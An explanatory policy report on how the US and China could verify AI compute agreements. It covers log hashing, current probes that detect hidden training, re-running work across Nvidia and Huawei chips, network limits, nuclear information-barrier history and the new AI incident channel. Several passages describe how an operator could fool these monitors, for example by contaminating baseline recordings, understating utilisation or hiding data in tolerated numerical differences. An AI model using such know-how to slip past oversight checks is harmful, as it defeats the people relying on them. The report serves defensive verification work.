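The operator keeps a log that divides the site's work into segments of, say, one chip-hour, and records the program, model weights, inputs and outputs for each. The log contains most of the company's secrets, so the operator gives the inspectors only a hash of each segment, which is a short string of characters computed from the data. Changing a single digit of the data produces a different hash, and in practice nobody can work back from the hash to the data. Once the inspectors hold the hashes, the operator cannot rewrite the log without their noticing.

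In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100s for about a month and published a hash for every training step, so that outsiders could repeat any step and compare. Hashing cut the training speed by 22%, though the team expects to remove most of that slowdown by computing the hashes on the AI chips.

The log is only the operator's account, so inspectors also need records that the operator did not write. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device that would hash all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator would store the data and produce any part inspectors later asked for, inside a secure facility where they could check it without reading it. A splitter in the optical cable would let the operator see everything the device sent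 to the inspectors. The researchers have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

This device would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out through the cables, but it would not stop the training itself. The weights could also fit on a memory stick, so guards would have to watch the doors as well.

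Electric current gives more direct evidence of what the chips are doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A statistical model, fitted only to the current during permitted activity (running an AI model, known as inference, or sitting idle), flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier classifiers, which learned from examples of training, were 97% to 98% accurate in ordinary tests, but Kimpson reports that detection fell as low as 43% when training was disguised in a way those examples did not include.

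One false alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if the observed rate held, 10,000 chips would set off about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore alarms from single chips, because a large training run needs thousands at once, but Kimpson tested only one chip, a small model and an operator who did not adapt to the detector. The method also depends on clean recordings of permitted work. If the recordings leave out a type of permitted work, the monitor may raise constant alarms, which at least reveal the mistake, but it can miss hidden training if the operator contaminates the recordings. Running some known training as a test exposes some of these missed detections but not all.

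### How many segments to re-run

Each month the inspectors choose segments at random and re-run them. To prevent either side from steering the choice, each could pick a secret number, hand over a hash of it, and reveal the number only after both hashes have been handed over. The two numbers together would determine the segments.

If inspectors re-run a fraction *r* of all segments and *n* segments are false, the chance of re-running at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With 1% re-run and 300 false, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If a re-run exposes a false segment only half the time, the chance of exposing at least one is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%.

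In the example, 300 false segments are 300 chip-hours, or about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, which is far less than a prohibited run. If the operator hid a run of 10²⁴ FLOP behind false entries, almost a tenth of the month's segments would be false, and 30 random re-runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. Inspectors therefore need very few re-runs to detect very large runs, but many more to catch small experiments. Re-running 1% of the work would occupy 100 H100s full time.

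Inspectors do not have to do more re-runs at a larger site. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) calculates that checking 3,200 random samples gives inspectors a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies 0.1% of the records, however many records there are.

Even if every sampled segment matches, the inspectors have to check that the log accounts for all the chip time. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting, and its aim is to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Avellar and Grunewald propose a formula for cloud companies that would also serve here:

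operations = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

The weak point is utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed that a job achieves. An operator could report that its permitted work runs at 25% of peak speed while actually running it at 40%. That would free more than a third of the chip time, enough for almost four prohibited runs a month. Inspectors can expose this by timing the re-run as well as checking its output, but they need to know how fast a competent operator could do the job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating that speed among the open research problems. American inspectors would find it especially hard for Huawei's chips, whose software is less familiar to them.

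### Why an honest re-run can give a different answer

Re-running 1% of the example's segments means 72,000 comparisons a month. If only one honest segment in a thousand failed to match, inspectors would have 72 false alarms to investigate each month. Exact matches would avoid this, but AI chips do not produce them by default, because they round their sums.

Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100 first, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100.4 again, so the answer is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, and rounds to 101. Another chip that adds in the second order but cuts off extra digits instead of rounding would get 100.

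A large model performs billions of such sums for every token. Most of the differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes which token scores highest, and the text diverges from there. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a model gave 80 different answers when asked the same question 1,000 times. In training, each step starts from the results of the last, so a difference can spread through the whole model.

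Cankaya found that much of this apparent randomness disappears if the log records a few more facts. Inference on Nvidia chips gave identical results when he held constant the chip type, the weights, the software versions, how the chips shared the work and how many requests they handled together. He did not have to slow the chips down. The exceptions were a few programs that add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

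Re-running a computation on a different type of chip may give different outputs, which makes checking harder between two incompatible programmes. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that outputs matched in 100% of tests within one generation of Nvidia chips and in 0% of tests between the A100 and its successor, the H100. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) finds that chips from the American companies AMD and Nvidia add and round differently inside the circuits that multiply matrices, where software cannot change the order of addition. Huawei's chips may differ even more. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) notes that the Ascend 910A, an older Huawei model, has no matrix circuits for 32-bit numbers, so software has to approximate them with 16-bit ones. There appears to be no published test that re-ran Ascend work on Nvidia chips and compared the results.

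### Comparing work across two stacks

The least demanding remedy is to accept small differences between the operator's output and an inspector's re-run. Karvonen and colleagues propose a method that requires no extra work from the operator. They re-run the model with the same random numbers and measure how far each of the operator's tokens is from the one the re-run would have chosen. When the operator runs the declared model, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. If the operator secretly substitutes a version with 4-bit weights, the difference is almost always clear within 300 tokens.

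The tolerance must still be wide enough for honest operators to pass. Karvonen and colleagues found that pooling honest results from two types of Nvidia chip made the smallest change they tested on one of their models harder to detect. A tolerance that covered both Nvidia and Huawei chips would probably have to be wider. Cankaya adds that an operator can hide information in any difference inspectors agree to ignore.

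The two sides could instead make the arithmetic reproducible. Fixing the order of the sums reduces the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), but this gives identical results only on chips with the same circuits. Donaghy and colleagues wrote software that gives the same results on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. Where the machines differ, it makes all of them behave like the least capable one. Training took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as with standard software, which China could hardly accept given its much smaller supply of chips.

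A newer method keeps enough digits that the order of addition no longer matters. In the example above, the exact sum is 100.8 in any order, so every chip that rounds once at the end gets 101. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) made this practical for training with 4-bit numbers, which are so short that a chip's ordinary circuits can often add them exactly. The software checks whether a result is certain to be exact and recomputes it if not. With this method, AMD and Nvidia chips trained an 8-billion-weight model identically for 200 steps. Each step took 12% to 61% longer on the larger inputs tested, and a 61% increase slows training as much as losing 38% of the chips. The test was short compared with the roughly 85,000 steps it took to train OPEN-1B.

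The third remedy avoids comparing stacks. Inspectors take chips at random from the operator's racks, put them in a room that both sides guard, and re-run the segments there. Only the result, match or no match, leaves the room. Work done on Huawei chips would be re-run on Huawei chips in China, and work done on Nvidia chips would be re-run on Nvidia chips in the United States.

Training is harder to check, because a step that used 10,000 chips may have to be rerun on 100, and dividing the work differently changes the order of the sums, which can change the result. The operator would need software whose results do not depend on how many chips share the work. Some Chinese engineers are already close to that. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes the software that trained DeepSeek-V4 as repeatable from end to end.

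| Remedy | Chips in published tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for small differences | Nvidia | None for the operator |
| Fixed order of sums | Nvidia | About 20% of matrix speed |
| Same arithmetic on every machine | Nvidia, Apple, ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times slower |
| Exact sums in 4-bit training | Nvidia, AMD | 12% to 61% more time per step |
| Operator's own chips in a guarded room | Nvidia (matching outputs only, without the room) | About 1% of the chips if 1% is re-run, plus the room |

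Inspectors could also imitate the operator's chips in software. Cankaya reproduced every rounding decision of four Nvidia chips on ordinary processors, and estimates that tens to hundreds of processors could check enough samples. But his program covers only inference on Nvidia chips, and inspectors would need to study Huawei's chips in the same detail. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, would remove the need to re-run it, but they are far too slow at present. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that would need about 41 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a modest model.

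The guarded room looks like the best place for the United States and China to start, because it does not require either side to redesign its chips or slow all of its work. Scher and Thiergart warn that a computing facility both sides trust is "a tall order", and the inspectors would still need assurance that nobody had tampered with its chips. Exact arithmetic could eventually let each side re-run the other's work on its own machines, but only if someone shows that it works on Ascend chips.

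### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, each a largely independent way of finding out whether a party is complying. The check described so far uses two of them. Only the first layer relies on mechanisms inside the AI chips.

| Layer | What it adds | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The closest view of what a chip runs | Basic versions on sale; secure metering still needs years of development |
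| Network taps | A record of data moving between chips that the operator did not write | Designs only; Cankaya and colleagues' version covers connections to the outside |
| Analogue sensors, with re-execution | Evidence that the logged work happened and used the expected chip time | Kimpson's one-chip test; re-execution tests on Nvidia and AMD chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of violations that instruments miss | Could start with little preparation |
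| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Evidence that does not depend on the other side's consent | Already in use |

Baker and colleagues (2025) argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, and that several together would cover one another's weak points. They also say that a violator could probably get around the first three layers until research advances substantially. The three layers that rely on people are ready sooner, though they work less well against a small, loyal staff.

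The 2026 tests have advanced the third layer most, but they were done in laboratories, and none involved a government trying to defeat the equipment. The first layer, on-chip mechanisms, has advanced less. Ansari (April 2026) cites an assessment that no working prototypes exist. These mechanisms also suit two separate stacks badly, because each side would have to trust the other's chips. Sensors and taps can be added to chips that neither side trusts, although the two governments would still have to agree on who makes and certifies these devices.

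### Large training runs and approved models

How much of this equipment inspectors need depends on what the operator claims. The easiest claim to check is that a site has not carried out a large training run, because such a run uses a lot of chip time and leaves several kinds of evidence.

A limit on network speed could prevent a large training run. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data after every step, while a model that answers questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. If a group produces 100,000 tokens a second and the formatting around each token takes about 200 bytes, as Cankaya and colleagues estimate, the group needs a connection of roughly 20 megabytes a second. At that speed, sending one full set of 16-bit updates for a model with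 100 billion weights would take 10,000 seconds, or almost three hours, for each training step.

Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need to see any code or weights, which makes this limit on communication between chips one of the least intrusive options. It works best against the largest training runs. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would take more than six years to perform 10²⁵ operations by themselves, but less than eight months to perform 10²⁴. Engineers are finding ways to train with less communication, which would weaken the limit.

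To check that a site runs only approved models, inspectors need to identify the weights it uses. The parties could keep a list of approved models' hashes and use re-runs to confirm that the outputs came from those weights. Karvonen and colleagues' tests suggest that this would expose a substitution quickly. If the operator also records some of the model's internal numbers, inspectors can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens, whereas they need 300 if they have only the text.

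It is harder to make the chips themselves block models that are not on the approved list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) compares this to the digital locks that publishers put on films and music, which have a poor record. It is also hard to decide which models belong on the list, because testers cannot reliably show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

### Limits on research

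Prohibited research is the hardest thing to rule out. A re-run can confirm that the operator did the logged work, but someone still has to judge whether that work was prohibited research.

An experiment may also be very small. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had created about half of the methods with less computing capacity than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations in total. An experiment of that size would take about 700 chip-hours in the example data centre, or 0.01% of the month's total. If the operator falsified segments of the log to hide the experiment, re-running 1% of the work would probably catch it. But the operator could also log the experiment truthfully and describe it as ordinary work.

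Scher lists 28 ways to check limits on research, of which five apply to declared chips:

- review training code for new methods
- review training data for prohibited improvements
- scan what people ask AI models, and the answers, for signs of research
- look for patterns of chip use that are typical of experiments
- allow only models that cannot do such research

He considers the first especially valuable. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project that finds a promising method will want to test it on a big cluster. Inspectors monitor the big clusters, and a reviewer could notice that the code contains something new. An AI system could review the code and report only whether it had found a violation, which would keep the rest of the code confidential.

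However, the reviewer needs a list of the old methods to recognise a new one. DeepSeek has published many of its methods, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep more of theirs secret. An unpublished American technique from before the treaty would look new unless the company had disclosed it to the reviewer. The American companies would therefore have to put some of their most valuable secrets into a system that China had helped to approve.

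Scanning questions and answers is even more intrusive, since it covers everything customers type. It may still become necessary as AI systems take over more research, because an AI system that reasons about a new training method is performing inference, and its chips would look much like those running a chatbot. Scher notes that users or models could disguise their requests. Because this research needs few chips, inspectors would also have to scan almost every cluster in the country for the check to be convincing.

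Some of the better checks focus on the people doing the research rather than on the chips. Scher suggests placing permanent auditors in the leading AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. He estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, few enough to interview regularly. He also expects a legal ban to cut the effort spent on such research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, although he calls this speculative. Auditors can ask why a team ran an experiment, whereas no current probe or re-run can show the reason. But they would be foreigners, or answer to foreigners, inside companies whose work both governments regard as vital to national security.

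### Switching the chips off

If governments wanted an agreement before these methods were ready, they could switch off some of the chips and let inspectors confirm that they had no power. Inspectors would then not need to check what those chips were computing. This is the simplest example of Scher and Thiergart's argument that physical access can often replace technology that does not yet exist.

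Inspectors could cut the power to a hall, seal the switches, and leave cameras and a power meter. Our example site draws about 10 megawatts when running, or roughly one kilowatt per H100, so a restart would be obvious. Smaller violations could go undetected. If lights, alarms and ventilation still used 50 kilowatts, inspectors could not rule out from the total alone that about 50 chips were running. They would need to meter those circuits separately or disconnect the racks.

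Most of the cost of switching off chips comes from leaving expensive machines idle. If an H100 and its share of the server cost $30,000 and stay useful for five years, switching off 10,000 of them would waste $60 million a year. The operator would save about $7 million a year on electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour. It would also lose whatever it earned from the chips, and its customers would lose the medical research, software and other permitted work the chips had been doing. For comparison, the 100 chips in a guarded room would cost $3 million at the same price.

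The arrangement is also easy to reverse. Even an immediate alarm might come too late, because the site could finish a prohibited run three days after power was restored. Removing the network cables and storing them elsewhere under joint guard would add some delay. Moving the chips out of the country would add more, but neither government is likely to accept that for its own chips.

The two sides would also have to agree on how many chips to switch off. If each switched off half of its compute, the United States would idle about 7 million H100-equivalents and China about 1 million, and the ratio between them would stay the same. If each switched off 1 million, China would lose half of its compute and the United States about 7%.

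## Who could build inspection equipment that both sides trust?

If the host country makes the meters, probes and network taps that inspectors would attach to a data centre, the inspectors cannot be sure that the readings are true. If the inspectors' country makes them, the host cannot be sure that they don't also record secrets and send them abroad. Inspectors authenticate a device by checking that it gives true readings, and the host certifies it by checking that it cannot leak secrets. Each check can undermine the other, because a host that takes a device apart to certify it has a chance to alter it, and so do inspectors who take it away to authenticate it.

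Inspection equipment that both sides trust would be easier to build if both programmes still ran on one company's chips. A back door (a hidden way into a device) would then endanger both, so both governments would have reason to help look for it. With two separate stacks, almost every advanced chip comes from a maker that at least one government distrusts.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or let anyone control them remotely.

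Nvidia's denial may well be true, but the company cannot prove it, even by opening up an H20. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, explains that the most advanced chips have tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. To map them, engineers would have to photograph a layer, strip it off and repeat, which destroys the chip. They also have no way to prove that the next chip off the production line is identical.

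According to Avellar and Grunewald, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved one tracking proposal, the Chip Security Act, in March 2026. The Act would require location checks on exported AI chips. One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it and cannot be in China.

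Engineers have already tried a basic version of this location check on the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip's built-in software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But ordinary internet routes are slower than a direct fibre, so the check has to allow for some extra delay, and a smuggler with a fast private line could use that allowance to make a chip seem closer to the server than it is. Someone who took over a server could also falsify the timings.

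A treaty device might use the same technology as a tracking feature, but the politics would be very different because both governments would agree beforehand on what it measured, both could examine it, and each would accept the same device at its own sites. By contrast, Washington would choose the tracking feature, receive its data and use it to enforce a restriction that Beijing rejects, and American data centres would not report their locations to China in return. A Chinese buyer also could not rule out that the software update that installed the feature had installed something else.

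Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export controls could be used to test treaty verification. Engineers would learn from the controls, but Beijing might become more suspicious of any later American equipment.

### How an information barrier works

Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in the 1990s, when the United States and Russia had large amounts of plutonium left over from their weapons programmes. Both countries wanted the IAEA to confirm that this plutonium would not go back into weapons, and the three parties worked on how to do this from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. Shea (2001), who headed the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that the parties considered every possible method of measurement and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets to an inspector who saw the raw data.

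Their solution was an information barrier:

1. The host puts a sealed container in front of detectors that record the neutrons and gamma rays coming from it.
2. The detectors pass their readings to a computer inside a shielded enclosure. The shielding keeps secrets in and keeps out any signal that could change the result.
3. The computer works out whether the container holds plutonium, how much it holds and which isotopes (variants of the atom) are present. It compares these results with agreed, unclassified reference values.
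4. A display tells the inspectors only whether each result is above or below its reference value.
5. If anyone opens the enclosure, a separate circuit disables the system.

The parties have to fix the reference values in advance. Otherwise, an inspector could work out a secret number by repeatedly changing them, since ten yes-or-no answers can narrow it to one part in 1,024.

The barrier protected the host better than it protected the inspectors. The host country would manufacture every device, and its security officials would certify it. The inspectors could test the device on plutonium samples that should pass and others that should fail, but a dishonest builder might add a hidden switch that made it work properly only during tests. Shea called authenticating the devices the IAEA's most challenging task. The problem was still unresolved when the project ended, according to VCDNP's *Results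 and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an account of a seminar at a disarmament research centre in Vienna.

### What Britain and Norway tried

In 2007 Britain and Norway began to design an information barrier together, so that neither would have to trust a machine the other had designed alone. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes the result. Each country built a prototype from the joint design, using standard commercial electronics. A green light meant that the container held the declared radioactive material, and a red light meant that it held too little or none. The device then deleted its data.

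The designers also made the device easy to take apart. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to swap any module for a spare, and they could then examine the removed one. After the measurement, they could examine everything except the most important part, the module that had processed the data, because it might still contain secrets.

In June 2009 the two countries tested the prototypes in a mock inspection in Norway. They swapped roles, so Norway played a nuclear-armed state called Torland and Britain played the inspectors from Luvania. The "weapon" contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Torland's staff took away the inspectors' phones and watches, supplied their pens and numbered notepads, and made every measurement while the inspectors watched. Both prototypes worked. But Torland supplied all the other equipment used in the secure area, and the exercise did not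 include authenticating any of it.

A second exercise, at a British nuclear weapons site in December 2010, went less well. The British hosts again supplied and operated the equipment, but they agreed to random selection and confirmatory inspection, according to a UK government presentation (2012). For security reasons, they would not give the Norwegian inspectors plans of the building or explain how they had made the container. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the inspectors therefore could not judge whether the hosts could fake a measurement, and left without a suitable inspection plan.

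The team tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay, in Scotland, in 2012, and by 2015, eight years after the project began, it could identify weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. Interpreting its results on an unknown object in a working weapons facility was still an open problem.

### Why no treaty used these devices

The Trilateral Initiative ended mainly because the governments lost interest. In six years it had held 98 joint events, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), and produced a draft agreement that states could sign with the IAEA. By September 2002, new administrations in Washington and Moscow had declared the project a success and left each state to negotiate such an agreement. Neither did, but scientists kept working on the equipment and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

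The treaties of the period did not need such a device either. The American–Russian arms treaty of 2002 had no verification provisions. New START (2010) brought inspections back, but it limited deployed warheads, missiles and bombers and did not cover dismantling warheads. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, who observed the British–Norwegian project, write in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (2010) that science and technology can do little to change the political conditions for disarmament.

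The history is therefore limited evidence for or against AI verification. Engineers built information barriers that worked, but they never had to convince a hostile government that its rival's device could be trusted. Even Britain and Norway, which are allies, had trouble when the host took security seriously.

### Building a device for a data centre

An AI monitor would have to run for years, while a warhead detector needs only one measurement at a time, so anyone who wanted to tamper with the monitor or spy through it would have much longer to do so. But the monitor's job could be very simple. The device that Cankaya and colleagues designed only has to hash traffic, and inspectors can calculate what the hashes should be.

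Both governments could publish the equipment's design and pay anyone who found a flaw. Harack and colleagues think that public testing could be more rigorous than what the two governments could do alone. Someone would still have to check that the device matches the published design, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists comparing a scanned chip with its design as an open research problem.

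**Parts from third countries.** American and Chinese engineers could jointly buy ordinary components from randomly chosen sellers in other countries. Manufacturers would not know which of their parts were going into a treaty device, so an intelligence service would have to tamper with a whole product line or intercept the purchase. But the two governments might struggle to agree on which parts to buy, because many common components are designed in the United States or made in China.

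The host can check for tampering by asking the inspectors for duplicate devices and taking some apart. Suppose the inspectors bring 20 devices, and the host picks ten at random to examine and installs the other ten. If examination always exposes an alteration, inspectors who altered five devices have less than a 2% chance of escaping detection, while those who altered only one have a 50% chance. Random checks therefore work well when cheating requires many altered devices, but poorly when it requires only one, and a single spying device in the right place might be enough. Replacing the equipment regularly improves the odds of detection. Inspectors who included one altered device in each of five deliveries would have only a 3% chance of escaping detection every time.

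Duplicates can also help with the gap in the British–Norwegian design. The host keeps the used data module, and the inspectors examine its unused duplicate. This works only if the host could not have altered the used module after the two were separated, so both sides would need to seal and watch it.

An inspection device with a simple job does not need an advanced chip. Intel's original Pentium processor of 1993 had about 3 million transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100. Engineers can examine a chip from the Pentium's era gate by gate under a microscope. Both countries have factories that make older types of chip, and Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could produce them together.

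The main drawback of old electronics is that they are slow, which limits where the device can be used. Electronics from 20 years ago could hash all the traffic allowed under Scher and Thiergart's network limit, about 20 megabytes a second for each group of chips. But the links between H100s inside a group can carry 900 gigabytes a second per chip, about 45,000 times as much and far more than an old chip could hash. Inspectors would have to accept that they could not see the traffic inside each group.

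**Two devices on one cable.** Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of each side installing its own device, with both devices hashing the same data. The inspectors could then rely on their own device instead of the host's. The host would not have to trust the inspectors' device, because it could calculate exactly which hashes that device ought to send and block anything else. The inspectors' device might still hide a message in the timing of its signals or send one by radio, so the host would release the hashes on a fixed schedule and put the device in a shielded box. This combination looks the most promising of the methods, although Harack and colleagues treat it as an open question and nobody seems to have tested it.

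Power sensors need similar care. Harack and colleagues note that measuring an AI chip's power use 1,000 times a second can, under some conditions, let someone extract data from the chip, but measuring a whole site's total power use does not carry the same risk. A detector like Kimpson's current probe would therefore have to keep its detailed recording behind an information barrier and report only whether it detected training.

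None of these methods would make the AI chips themselves trustworthy. Inspectors can partly avoid that problem when they re-run logged work by giving the chips doing the re-run the inputs but not the answer the operator recorded. Those chips should then be able to produce that answer only by doing the work, and a separate, simple device can compare the two answers.

### A data centre under joint guard

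The re-runs need a secure location. A guarded room inside each country would be cheaper, but the host could seize it at any time. Harack and colleagues favour a neutral data centre under joint guard, perhaps in a third country. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both sides agreed. Each side might also keep the right to erase or destroy every memory device in the building if it feared an attack.

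For verification alone, the site could be small and work without an internet connection. But it would need chips from both stacks, since results can differ between types of chip.

A government might also back its promise to comply by moving part of its ordinary AI work to a neutral site, where it would risk losing the chips if it broke the agreement. This would suit the United States better than China, which has fewer chips to put at risk and would find it harder to replace them.

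Security is the greatest obstacle. Companies would have to send their model weights and training data to a building where a rival's engineers worked every day. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, but they say the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They cite a study which found that few institutions, if any, can withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states. A site containing secrets from both American and Chinese AI companies would attract those attackers. Several governments might want to host the site, but the two parties would need a host that neither the United States nor China could pressure into letting its agents in.

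### How long would it take?

The published estimates depend mostly on whether engineers have to change the AI chips:

| Equipment | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Separate devices, such as network taps | Several months at the fastest | Harack and colleagues |
| Location checks on existing chips | About a year | Avellar and Grunewald |
| A full system for checking rules on data centres | A few years | Harack and colleagues |
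| New meters inside AI chips, in widespread use | 5.5 to 8 years | Ansari |

The last estimate would mean waiting until 2032 at the earliest, even if work began now. The meters would not need much space. Ansari describes a design in which 10,000 small security blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. But Nvidia and Huawei would both have to take part, and neither side has a way to check the other's finished chips.

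People who think equipment could be ready in time can point out that separate devices avoid most of this. Britain and Norway had working prototypes about two years after they started, and American and Soviet scientists prepared the Joint Verification Experiment in about a year. Ansari argues that the devices need only meet the IAEA's standard, which requires equipment to show evidence of tampering but not to make tampering impossible.

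Engineers have also begun to build hardware. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system that combines network taps with re-runs on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The article also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat monitoring equipment on H100 servers. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Both descriptions come from the people doing the work, and neither gives a completion date or a cost.

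The case against is that a rival may not accept a device even if the prototype works. The Trilateral Initiative's prototype appeared 13 years after the project began, and the British–Norwegian device was still in the laboratory after eight. AI companies install a new generation of chips every year or two, and each generation might need new connectors, new recordings of normal power use and another round of authentication. Both 2026 projects use Nvidia hardware, and neither mentions tests on Huawei's chips or a role for Chinese engineers.

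The optimists have the better argument about simple devices outside the chip, such as slow network taps and site power meters. The nuclear projects spent much of their time waiting for governments, so a determined effort by both countries could probably produce a few trusted devices in two to four years. The pessimists are probably right about anything that requires trust in the AI chip itself. Even the faster estimate assumes that American and Chinese engineers design the devices together from the start, and they do not appear to have begun.

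## What can a channel for AI incidents achieve without inspections?

The United States and China can warn each other about a runaway AI agent without the inspection equipment that could take them years to build. The government that receives a warning can search its own computers for the agent, so it can act without trusting the sender very much. The two countries have agreed in principle to exchange such warnings, but by early December 2026 they had not published any rules for doing so.

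### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them at a summit near San Francisco. American officials complained that China was misusing AI, and Chinese officials complained about American technology restrictions. The governments issued no joint statement and held no second round.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. The two governments gave up little by agreeing, since neither wants software to make that decision. The agreement also included no way to verify compliance.

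AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. SCMP (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, reported a few days later that China's foreign ministry had confirmed plans for a formal dialogue. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that they used the phrase "strategic stability" for different things, with Washington presenting a set of deals and Beijing presenting a doctrine.

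Trade negotiators took over the preparations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington, and China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue. According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Bessent said the American side had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. On the morning of the summit Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". The two governments announced the channel anyway, in texts that ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes:

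| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but kept its own. The bigger problem is that neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

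In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for more coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. The account does not mention the channel or military AI.

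Bessent gave a more specific version on CNBC, saying the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). That would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, points out that no written statement from the talks contains it. Nobody has explained what human involvement means either. The Czech news site Centrum.cz, in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm each strike. Beijing has not published anything similar, so the only source for the understanding is one American official's description of a conversation.

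On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when negotiations would begin. The two presidents planned to meet again in Miami in December. Neither government appears to have said whether the incident channel is working, who staffs it, or whether anyone has sent a test message.

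### What four older arrangements had to settle

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The hotline that opened the following August carried typed text instead of speech. Under an annex to the agreement, the Americans supplied Moscow with teleprinters that printed Latin letters, and the Soviets supplied Washington with Cyrillic ones. Both ends encrypted messages on a commercially available Norwegian machine, using tapes of random characters that each side prepared for its own messages and delivered through its embassy. This let the two governments communicate in secret without showing each other their own codes. Two AI programmes that distrust each other's technology would need a similar arrangement.

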